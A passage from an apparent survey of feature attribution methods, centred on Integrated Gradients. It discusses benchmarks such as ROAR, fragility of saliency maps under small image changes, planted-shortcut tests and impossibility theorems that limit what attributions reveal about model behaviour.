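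Squared SmoothGrad squares the attributions of each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. For an attribution g that varies from copy to copy,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[g]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g).$$

The first term on the right is the square of ordinary SmoothGrad. It is close to zero where positive and negative values cancel, so the two new methods agree there. Both therefore give high scores to pixels whose attributions fluctuate strongly, while SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out.

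Part of IG's poor result comes from ranking pixels by signed value. The 10% of pixels left in the image are then those with the most negative attributions, which can be as informative as the most positive ones. Squaring IG's attributions, without averaging, made it perform slightly better than a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues infer that the size of an attribution may matter more than its sign. They also ran IG with a black baseline and only 25 steps, so its attributions may have been far from the true integral.

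Much of the remaining gap may reflect the shape of the maps. The squared variants remove whole objects, while speckled maps leave neighbouring pixels whose colours a retrained network can still use. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and in a related benchmark, ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy did not drop for IG until 70% of the pixels were removed, and blurring alone raised the score of another method's maps to the level of Grad-CAM. Blur cannot fully explain the results, however, because a random ranking beat IG despite being as speckled as a map can be.

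A deeper objection is that the map explains the original network, not the retrained one. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only x₁ when x₂ carries the same information. A correct map attributes the model's output to x₁. But if x₁ is removed, a new model can learn from x₂ with no loss of accuracy, so the correct map fails the benchmark.

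Hooker and colleagues accept that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal so that a late, sudden drop can expose redundancy. They consider a fall in accuracy the informative outcome, because the removed pixels were then very likely useful to the original model as well. I therefore read the benchmark results as strong evidence that IG does not find the pixels that carry a dataset's information, but as much weaker evidence about whether IG describes a particular network. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found IG weak on this test and notes that this happened even though IG satisfies completeness and sensitivity.

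### Signed or absolute values

Keeping or discarding the signs of the attributions makes a difference even without retraining. Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a chest scan used a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels stand out. They erased pixels once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and scored each method by the area between the two accuracy curves (multiplied by ten in the table). They also measured how well the maps matched regions outlined by experts, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5.

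| Method | Erasure, signed | Erasure, absolute | Expert regions, signed | Expert regions, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| IG, black and white | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.4 | 6.1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With signed attributions, IG did no better than chance on the erasure test. Erasing its most negative pixels quickly reduced accuracy, so Brocki and colleagues conclude that those pixels were actually evidence for the right answer. This poses a problem for Sundararajan and Taly's defence, which relies on the signs. Dropping the signs gives a ranking that does better on these scans, but the resulting picture may look similar for an untrained network.

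### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classify the same digit images with different pixel values. The first takes images in which black is 0 and white is 1. The second takes the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and its first-layer biases are adjusted to cancel the change. If m is the shift added to the input, w a unit's weights and b its original bias, the new bias is b − wᵀm. Corresponding images then produce the same outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that they should also produce the same map, a requirement they call input invariance.

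Plain gradients met this requirement, but gradient times input did not. IG failed with a baseline of zeros because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. A pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes −0.2 in the second coding, and its attribution in a linear model changes from 0.8w to −0.2w. IG passed with a black image as the baseline, because black is 0 in the first coding and −1 in the second, which leaves xᵢ − x′ᵢ unchanged.

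They then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern, and every IG baseline they tried failed, with the checkerboard showing up in the map. SmoothGrad inherited the result of whatever method it was applied to. But the failure is avoidable. If the baseline moves with the data, from x′ to x′ + m, then

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x',$$

and the gradients along the path are the same as before, so IG passes for any shift. The experiment used a uniform image of the lowest pixel value, whereas the old black image now looks like a checkerboard. It is thus a result about baselines more than about IG. The practical danger remains, because developers rescale inputs all the time, and in sound or text a baseline that has lost its meaning is harder to notice than in a picture.

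### Small changes to the image

Maps can also change when the network and the coding stay the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a small network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG, although the overall shape of the maps hardly changed.

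Deliberate changes of the same size altered the maps more. The attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that changes the map fastest and keeps only images that the network still gives the original label. It needs the derivative of a gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network, so it computes its steps on a smoothed copy and then applies the real network to the altered image. In one photograph, the highlights moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

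Ghorbani and colleagues are careful about what this means. If a network's gradients differ between two nearly identical images, a correct map has to differ too, and the fault lies with the network. A theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues puts a limit on the effect for smooth networks. Suppose that the derivative with respect to feature i never exceeds M in size, that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that feature i ranges over an interval of width r. Then for any two inputs x and y,

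$$|\mathrm{IG}_i(y) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)| \;\le\; \Bigl(M + \frac{rL}{2}\Bigr)\,\lVert y - x\rVert .$$

The bound has two parts. The first is the change in the feature, yᵢ − xᵢ, multiplied by an average derivative of at most M. The second comes from the difference between the derivatives along the two paths. Both paths start at the same baseline, so at position α they are only α‖y − x‖ apart, which averages to half the distance between x and y. The plain gradient is evaluated at x and y themselves, which are the full distance apart, and this may be part of why IG resisted the attack better.

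For networks with ReLU or max units, no such L exists, and IG can jump, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂). With smooth units, L is finite but can still be large. Ghorbani and colleagues analyze a smooth function of one weighted sum of the pixels. A tiny coordinated change to every pixel alters this function's gradient in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with the number of pixels.

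### Planted shortcuts

In the remaining tests, the experimenters plant the right answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers then compared each method's map with an ideal map that gives all the attribution to the background. They used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, which equals 1 for identical pictures. IG scored 0.70, narrowly the highest of fifteen methods, and SmoothGrad scored 0.63.

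Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which did best under ROAR, scored 0.063 and 0.075. When Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal map by the attributions of the empty background, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, and IG scored 0.85. The ranking depended on which map was used as the ideal.

Zhou and colleagues dispute that the background was the right answer. They trained networks on the same data and reached high accuracy from the animals alone, so a network could use the animal, the background or both. To remove this ambiguity, they scramble the labels and then add an artefact that matches the new labels. Only the artefact then predicts the label, so an accurate network must be using it. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with artefacts such as a watermark or a change of hue, and about 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested, which included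 SmoothGrad but not IG, consistently put nearly all its attribution on the artefact. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in artefact regions that covered 40% of the image.

A map should also not highlight a shortcut that the network ignores. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some networks to rely on a small hospital tag and others to ignore it, then tested both kinds on images with the tag. The scores measure how similar each map is to one that highlights only the tag.

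| Method and network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, network relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| IG, network ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad, network relies on the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, network ignores the tag | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

On the dog photographs, IG's map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the tag made no difference as when it did. Some of that similarity may come from the empty parts of both maps, which the measure also counts, but a developer looking at the maps would still have trouble telling the two cases apart. Every method did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had also found that some methods tend to highlight features that make no difference.

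Developers usually don't know which shortcut to look for. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the tag, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their numbers don't clearly support this, because IG's maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. A better argument is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, and that a developer rarely has a clean copy of the network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same setting and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods.

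People made limited use of the maps even when the maps were right. In the 2020 study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 how readily they would recommend a dog classifier for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With IG, it was 3 for both. The 2022 study had 200 participants and did not include IG. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the shortcut network a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about shortcuts. Those who saw only predictions gave it a median of 4.

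Mislabelled training data changed the maps even less. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues flipped a tenth of the labels and compared maps of the same image from networks trained with the right and the wrong label for it. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods. Participants rejected the faulty network, but mostly because its predictions were wrong.

### Newer models and current rankings

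Rankings of attribution methods on image classifiers do not carry over to text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted words as shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers, including the transformer BERT, and compared many settings of four popular methods. Settings that earlier work had dismissed as inferior sometimes found the planted words better than the recommended settings did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to the maps built into its own vision transformer, and the maps changed markedly when the weights were random. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings so that the right answer is certain, but its tasks look primitive compared with real ones.

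IG's rank among attribution methods varies between tests. It did far worse than XRAI in Aksoy's test on skin lesions, but better than Blur IG and Guided IG in FunnyBirds, which uses images of artificial birds. FunnyBirds checks the map against the model's behaviour, and by that test the newer paths are not clearly better than IG's straight one.

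## The 2024 impossibility theorem

An experiment can show that a map misleads about one network, but not whether more integration steps or a better baseline would have helped. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) set such details aside. They assumed perfectly computed attributions and asked what a user can infer from them about the model's behaviour near the input. They proved that, for IG, SHAP and many related methods, the user does no better in the worst case than by guessing at random. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. Been Kim, one of the four researchers, had earlier worked on both *Sanity Checks* and the ROAR benchmark.

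### Explanations as hypothesis tests

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant, and income gets an attribution of +0.2. The applicant will probably conclude that earning more would raise the score. A developer who sees that the watermark on an X-ray got almost no attribution will probably conclude that the model ignores watermarks. Both conclusions are about counterfactual model behaviour, which is how the output would change if a feature changed near the given input. Neither follows from the definition of IG, because IG compares the input with a baseline that may be far away.

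Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding a model" has no clear meaning until someone names a concrete task, so they treat each task as a statistical test. The user picks a feature j and a radius δ, and considers only inputs whose value for that feature lies between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. The test compares two hypotheses about how the model behaves on these inputs. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as feature j changes, and the alternative is that it varies significantly.

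A test is any rule h that takes the list of attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. One such rule rejects whenever feature j has an attribution above 0.1 in absolute value. Other rules might use the ranks of all the features, or involve some randomness. If A(f) is the list of attributions for a model f, the quality of a test depends on two rates:

$$\mathrm{TNR} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\bigl[1 - h(A(f))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(A(f)).$$

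H₀ contains the models for which the null hypothesis is true, and H₁ those for which the alternative is. The true negative rate (TNR) is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of correctly rejecting it. "Inf" means the lowest value over all models in the set, so both rates are worst cases. A test has a true positive rate of 0.9 only if it rejects with probability at least 0.9 for every model in H₁.

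A perfect test has a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 1. Random guessing ignores the attributions and rejects with some fixed probability c, so its true positive rate is c and its true negative rate is 1 − c. Changing c raises one rate and lowers the other, but their sum is always 1. Only a test that extracts some information from the attributions can have a sum above 1.

### The theorem

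The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, as any family of ReLU networks of reasonable size does. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood or, if the method draws baselines at random, that the baseline has some probability of lying outside it.

Without the second assumption, the result would be false. For a model with one feature, an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and a radius of 1, the neighbourhood includes the baseline. By completeness, the attribution equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. It is therefore positive if the output rises throughout the neighbourhood and negative if the output falls throughout, so its sign distinguishes the two cases without error.

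The attribution method must be complete and what Bilodeau and colleagues call linear. Their condition is narrower than the 2017 linearity axiom. It applies only to additive models, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), and requires feature j to get the same attribution in f as in fⱼ alone. The 2017 axiom and the dummy axiom together imply this condition, because the other terms do not depend on xⱼ and so add nothing to its attribution.

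Under these conditions, every test satisfies

$$\mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} \le 1.$$

Because h can be any rule, the limit applies however the attributions are interpreted. Taking absolute values does not avoid it, and neither does keeping the signs, which was the basis of Sundararajan and Taly's defence of IG. More computation does not help either, because the theorem already assumes exact attributions.

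### Three models with one feature

The idea of the proof fits into an example with a single feature. Let the input be x = 1, the baseline 0 and the radius 0.1, and consider three models:

$$f_1(t) = t, \qquad f_2(t) = \begin{cases} 1.5t & t \le 0.8 \\ 2 - t & t > 0.8 \end{cases}, \qquad f_3(t) = \begin{cases} 5 - 5.25t & t \le 0.8 \\ t & t > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

By completeness, the only feature's attribution is f(1) − f(0), which is 1 − 0 = 1 for both f₁ and f₂, so it doesn't show that f₁ rises near the input while f₂ falls. The predictions don't distinguish the two functions either, because both return 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

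The third model, f₃, is identical to f₁ above 0.8, so the two respond identically to any small change in the input. But f₃ equals 5 at the baseline, so its attribution is 1 − 5 = −4. Two models can therefore behave differently near the input and get the same attribution, or behave identically there and get attributions of opposite sign.

The limit on the two rates follows from the first pair. Let the null hypothesis be that the output falls near x and the alternative that it rises. Both models have an attribution of 1, so the test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, h(1), for each. Its true positive rate is at most h(1) because of f₁, and its true negative rate is at most 1 − h(1) because of f₂, so the two rates add up to at most 1.

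The same construction works for any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and any attribution a. It sets the output at the baseline to f(x) − a and joins the two parts with a straight line. The second model, 1.5t − 2.5 ReLU(t − 0.8), is a simple network with only one ReLU and a direct connection from input to output.

If the baselines are random, the average output over them must equal f(x) − a instead, which is still easy to arrange. For example, if one baseline in ten lies well outside the neighbourhood, raising the model's output there by 10 raises the average by 1 without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

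### Many features at once

With many features, one can build such a function for each feature and add them up. By the condition on additive models, each feature keeps the attribution it had alone. For example, suppose the input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the second feature contributes a function that climbs from 0 to 3 by t = 0.8 and then stays flat. Adding this function to f₂ gives a model with attributions of 1 and 3. The linear model x₁ + 3x₂ has the same attributions and the same output, 4. Raising either feature raises the linear model's output, but in the other model, raising the first feature lowers the output and small changes to the second have no effect.

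*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any list of attributions. The limit on the two rates follows from this stronger result, which also means that the failure is not confined to a few unusual pairs of models. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, for every model that a test judges correctly, there is an equally simple one that it judges incorrectly.

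### Recourse and spurious features

Two practical tasks fit the framework directly. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know how to change a feature to move a prediction in the desired direction. The test must distinguish a score that rises with the feature from one that falls, which is the choice between f₁ and f₂.

A lending model could behave like f₂. Suppose a bank's model gives applicants with a few credit cards a higher score than applicants with none, but gives a low score to those with many. For an applicant with five cards and a baseline of zero, the number of cards may receive a positive attribution. This correctly reflects that five cards score higher than none, but a sixth card would lower the score.

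In the second task, a developer checks for a spurious feature, which the model should ignore. Attributions can overstate or understate the model's sensitivity to such a feature. For example, in the saturated network from earlier, the feature gets an attribution of 1 at x = 2 although the output is flat there.

The opposite error is more dangerous for an audit. The function ½ + |t − ½| equals 1 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the feature gets zero attribution when the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. But the output rises at rate 1 near the input. If t were the brightness of a watermark, the developer would see zero attribution for it and wrongly conclude that fading it slightly would leave the score unchanged.

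IG's attribution of 1 for f₂ correctly measures how much the score changed between the baseline and the input. A developer who wants to know whether the presence of a watermark matters at all may even prefer this measure, provided the baseline is an image without the watermark. But with several features, attributions can fail for this purpose too, as in the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), where IG gives x₂ an attribution of zero.

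However, the chemist in the 2009 work on drug discovery needed to know what a small change to a compound would do, which IG does not measure.

### Why plain gradients do better here

The gradients of f₁ and f₂ at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so their signs distinguish the two models. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also shows that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient correctly identifies whether the output rises or falls.

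This reverses the argument that led to IG. The saturated network's zero gradient at x = 2 is the correct answer for someone asking about small changes there, but that argument treated it as a failure.

How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. A steep slope can reverse a thousandth of a unit away, and the gradient at one point does not show this. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient at a point does not usefully narrow down the possible models. The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be low.

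Curvature limits how far the slope at a point can be used to predict whether the output will rise. If the slope at x is s > 0 and the second derivative never exceeds M in size, the slope stays positive for at least a distance of s/M. With s = 1 and M = 4, the output is certain to rise as x increases by up to 0.25. Without a value for M, the user cannot guarantee a rise over any particular distance. A zero gradient is even harder to interpret, because the function may not be flat nearby. For example, 1 − (t − 1)² has a slope of zero at t = 1 but falls on both sides.

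### Which methods the theorem covers

IG and every other method with a fixed path meet the theorem's conditions, and so do averages over such paths, including the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

For questions about one feature, even fewer assumptions are enough. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that completeness and the dummy axiom alone determine the attributions of a model that depends on a single feature. The dummy axiom gives every other feature zero, so completeness gives this feature the whole difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. The pair f₁ and f₂ is therefore a counterexample for any method that satisfies both axioms, whether or not it is linear.

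Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that Guided IG breaks the linearity axiom but satisfies the other two. It also meets the narrower condition on additive models, because the derivative with respect to xⱼ in such a model depends on xⱼ alone. Integrating it gives fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ) regardless of when the other features move, so Guided IG's choice of path does not change the attributions for these models.

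The table compares several methods on f₁ and f₂, again with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Method | Attribution for f₁ (rising) | Attribution for f₂ (falling) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, Guided IG, DeepLIFT, Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Path-sampled IG | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| LIME, deleting the feature | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1 | −0.60 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |

Path-sampled IG is not complete in the usual sense. It gives the two models different values, but both are positive, and a slightly different f₂ would make them equal.

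The theorem does not cover LIME or SmoothGrad because neither is complete, but this does not guarantee that they succeed. When LIME explains text or images, it deletes whole pieces of the input and records the output, so for a model of one feature it uses only the outputs at 0 and 1. These are the same for f₁ and f₂, so LIME cannot distinguish the models, however it fits a line to the outputs. A version of LIME that samples values close to the input would not have this problem.

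SmoothGrad gives the right sign when the noise is small compared with the distance to the kink. But with σ = 1, its attribution for f₂ is about +0.05, because 42% of the noisy copies land on the rising part. The attribution describes a neighbourhood whose size depends on σ, so a user who sets σ by how clean the map looks is also choosing the neighbourhood unintentionally.

The theorem still applies to methods such as XRAI that add up attributions over regions. If a model depends on only one pixel, the total for any region that contains the pixel equals that pixel's attribution.

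### Are the bad cases rare?

Both rates are worst cases, so a test that judged every model correctly except f₁ and f₂ would still have rates that sum to at most 1, no better than random guessing. Ordinary training may seldom produce a model whose output reverses direction just before the input, in which case the theorem would matter little in practice.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also gives an average-case result. For a randomly drawn polynomial, under a condition on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign (positive where the output falls or negative where it rises) more than a quarter of the time. This is much weaker than the main theorem. Guessing would give the wrong sign half the time, so attributions could still be quite informative under this result.

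The condition also excludes the all-zero baseline, the most common default, and the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baselines average zero. To see how much this matters, let the model be a₁t + a₂t², with both coefficients drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and let the input be 1. The model's slope at that input is a₁ + 2a₂.

With a baseline of 0, the attribution is a₁ + a₂, and its sign differs from that of the slope in about 10% of cases. This share is higher for polynomials of higher degree but stays below 17% at this input. If the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the quadratic terms cancel and the attribution is a₁, which has the wrong sign in 35% of cases. For these random models, at least, an attribution with a zero baseline is a fair but unreliable guide to the local slope.

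Smoothness helps for the same reason that it helps with gradients. For one feature at a distance d from its baseline, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\bigl|\,[f(x) - f(x')] - f'(x)(x - x')\,\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2} M d^2,$$

where M again limits the size of the second derivative. With d = 1 and M = 1, an attribution of 1 guarantees a slope between 0.5 and 1.5. The pair f₁ and f₂ is possible only because f₂ has a kink, where the curvature is infinite.

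Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a version for many features. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity, and that respond in a bounded way to changes in the model. If the model's curvature is low, any such method gives attributions close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. They read this as a criticism of the axioms, which in their view are so restrictive that any method that satisfies them has the weaknesses of gradient times input. The theorem also shows where attributions are safe to use for recourse.

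Their limit is probably too loose to be reassuring for an image classifier, because it grows in proportion to the number of features. They extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but the curvature at each kink grows without bound as the smoothing gets finer, so the guarantee disappears for the unsmoothed network that the developer uses.

### The experiments

To find out whether trained networks resemble f₁ or f₂, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, including wine-quality ratings and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained ten networks on each, explained 20 examples and compared the attributions with how the networks behaved near those examples. For recourse, the task was to decide whether the output rose or fell with a feature, and for spurious features, whether the output varied with the feature at all. They ran IG with two baselines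 and also tested SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME.

Each threshold for the test gives a pair of true positive and true negative rates, and the pairs form a curve. Random guessing gives the diagonal where the two rates add up to 1. The curves for SHAP and IG mostly stayed close to this diagonal. In some cases plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better, as one would expect of methods based on the model's behavior near the input.

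Bilodeau and colleagues also report accuracy, which can mislead when the data are unbalanced. If the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, a test that always predicts a rise is right 80% of the time without using the attributions. They therefore compare accuracy with the best that guessing could achieve on the same data, and SHAP and IG did not beat that baseline.

The theorem does not predict these results, although the paper describes them as what the theory prescribes. The theorem limits the rates for the worst model in each set, whereas the curves average over networks from ordinary training. Those averages could have been well above the diagonal without contradicting the theorem. The fact that they were not is separate evidence, and it suggests that misleading attributions are common, which is more worrying for practitioners than the theorem itself.

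The experiment computed IG attributions with only 20 integration steps. That may be enough for small networks on tabular data, but on CIFAR-10 Sotoudeh and Thakur had needed several times as many on average to come close to the exact attributions. Some of the errors on images may therefore come from the approximation. Because the theorem concerns exact attributions, this part of the experiment does not quite test it.

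For images, Bilodeau and colleagues sampled ten pixels. Changing one pixel slightly barely affects most image classifiers, so the test had to detect weak effects, whereas a real watermark covers many pixels that change together. The shortcut experiments of Adebayo and colleagues tested whole backgrounds, and there IG's maps came closer to the ideal map than any other method's. These findings are compatible because a map can be roughly right about a large region and useless for individual pixels. The tabular results do not have this weakness, because people do ask about single columns, such as the acidity of a wine.

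### Later work

Later papers often cite the theorem and sometimes misstate it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, wrongly describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem starts from that fact. The theorem also does not concern disagreement. On f₂, IG, Guided IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value agree, and all four give a feature a positive attribution even though increasing it lowers the score.

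Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, despite the theorem, a user can still tackle questions about recourse or spurious features by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

Günther and colleagues go further than the theorem, conjecturing that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. They cite Bilodeau and colleagues as supporting evidence. On this view, the problem is less completeness than explaining a complicated function one point at a time.

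For a model with one feature, many explanations together can succeed where one fails. The attribution of f₂ is 1 at an input of 1 and 0.9 at an input of 1.1, and because the baseline is fixed, the difference shows that the output falls. This is less simple with several features. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) studies the common practice of dropping a feature when its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset is close to zero.

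They constructed a model with two features whose data lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the ring, yet the output depends on it. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repair the procedure by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. A small average SHAP value then justifies dropping the feature. The repaired procedure measures whether a feature matters across the whole dataset, so it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know about one decision.

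*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) separately tests whether explanations support recourse, using a model built from decision trees. To pass, an explanation must name at least one feature that the person can change to get the desired prediction, that works in one direction only, and that most people would know whether to raise or lower. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP and LIME passed. The requirement is strict, and the test did not include IG. But LIME did badly even though the theorem does not cover it, so giving up completeness is not enough to make a method suitable for recourse.

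## Other impossibility results and ways around them

The 2024 theorem covers only methods that are complete and linear, but four other theorems show that obstacles would remain even without completeness. Three of them also apply to plain gradients, and one holds even if every model has a perfect explanation.

### Completeness and local weights

A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes w·x + b in each, with weights w and a constant b that are fixed within the region. Someone asking how the network behaves near an input might expect all inputs in one region to get the same explanation. Plain gradients have this property, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call weak dependence in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

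They prove that no map can have this property and also be complete. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one, because it requires only that one can calculate the output from the map and the input. The proof counts numbers. With D features, a region's formula has D weights and a constant, but a map has only D entries. Two different formulas must therefore share a map, which cannot give the right output for both throughout the region. (This assumes that the map changes continuously with the weights. Otherwise one entry could store two numbers by interleaving their digits, though no practical method does that.)

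IG is complete, so it has to violate weak dependence. The following function is a continuous version of Srinivas and Fleuret's example:

$$F(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) + 3x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1).$$

It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are between 0 and 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, the attributions are:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
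| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. IG still ranks x₂ first at the nearest input, because two thirds of the path to it lies in the lower region, where x₂ has the larger weight. The attributions are correct for the whole path, but we cannot reliably infer the weights at the input from their order.

The conflict disappears in ReLU networks without biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. In such networks the output equals the gradient times the input. For networks with biases, Srinivas and Fleuret propose giving credit to the biases too:

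$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial b_k}.$$

These terms, which they call full-gradients, satisfy both properties. In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full-gradients attribute the whole output to the first 1 in the formula, which is a bias, and nothing to x. The drawback is that a user who asked about the inputs gets an answer partly about the network's biases. Two networks that compute the same function can have different biases, so full-gradients also violate implementation invariance. For image classifiers, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into one saliency map, which they acknowledge can't have both properties.

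### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, plain gradients and IG, amount to fitting a linear model to the network. They differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure error. For IG with a zero baseline, the neighbourhood is the line from zero to the input, and the error is the squared difference between the linear model's gradient and the network's. The network's average gradient along the line minimises this error.

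Their "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another, unless the model is itself linear. For example, the line y = x fits |x| perfectly near x = 1 but is off by 2 at x = −1. The best line for the whole interval from −1 to 1 is y = ½, which is off by ½ at −1, 0 and 1. Every line is therefore off by at least ½ somewhere in the interval, and one can always choose a neighbourhood that includes that point.

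This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the bad neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about. The 2024 theorem is stronger in this respect, because the failure it describes occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about. Han and colleagues' result still helps explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the methods describe different neighbourhoods, they can disagree without any being wrong. Han and colleagues conclude that users should name the neighbourhood first and then choose the method that fits it.

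### Recourse and continuity

Two loan applicants with nearly identical records should presumably get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can both guarantee this and give every applicant useful advice.

They assume that a person can change the input by at most δ and wants a certain improvement, such as a rise of at least τ in the score. An attribution provides recourse if it points towards a reachable input that achieves the improvement. If no such input exists, any attribution is allowed. The other requirement is continuity, so the attribution must not jump when the input changes slightly.

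Their running example is an automatic check of profile pictures. Let x be the brightness of the person minus that of the background. The check accepts a picture if x² is large enough, so it can accept a bright person on a dark background or the reverse. Suppose the user can change x by at most 1 and needs x² to rise by ½. Increasing x by 1 raises x² by 2x + 1, which is enough if x is at least −¼. Decreasing x by 1 is enough if x is at most ¼. The attribution must therefore be negative below −¼ and positive above ¼, so a continuous attribution must be zero somewhere in between. There it gives the user no direction, even though either would work.

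SmoothGrad returns 2x here at any noise level, so it fails only at x = 0, where the person and the background are equally bright. For one such rejected picture, IG, SHAP and LIME also produced flat maps, although darkening the background would have helped.

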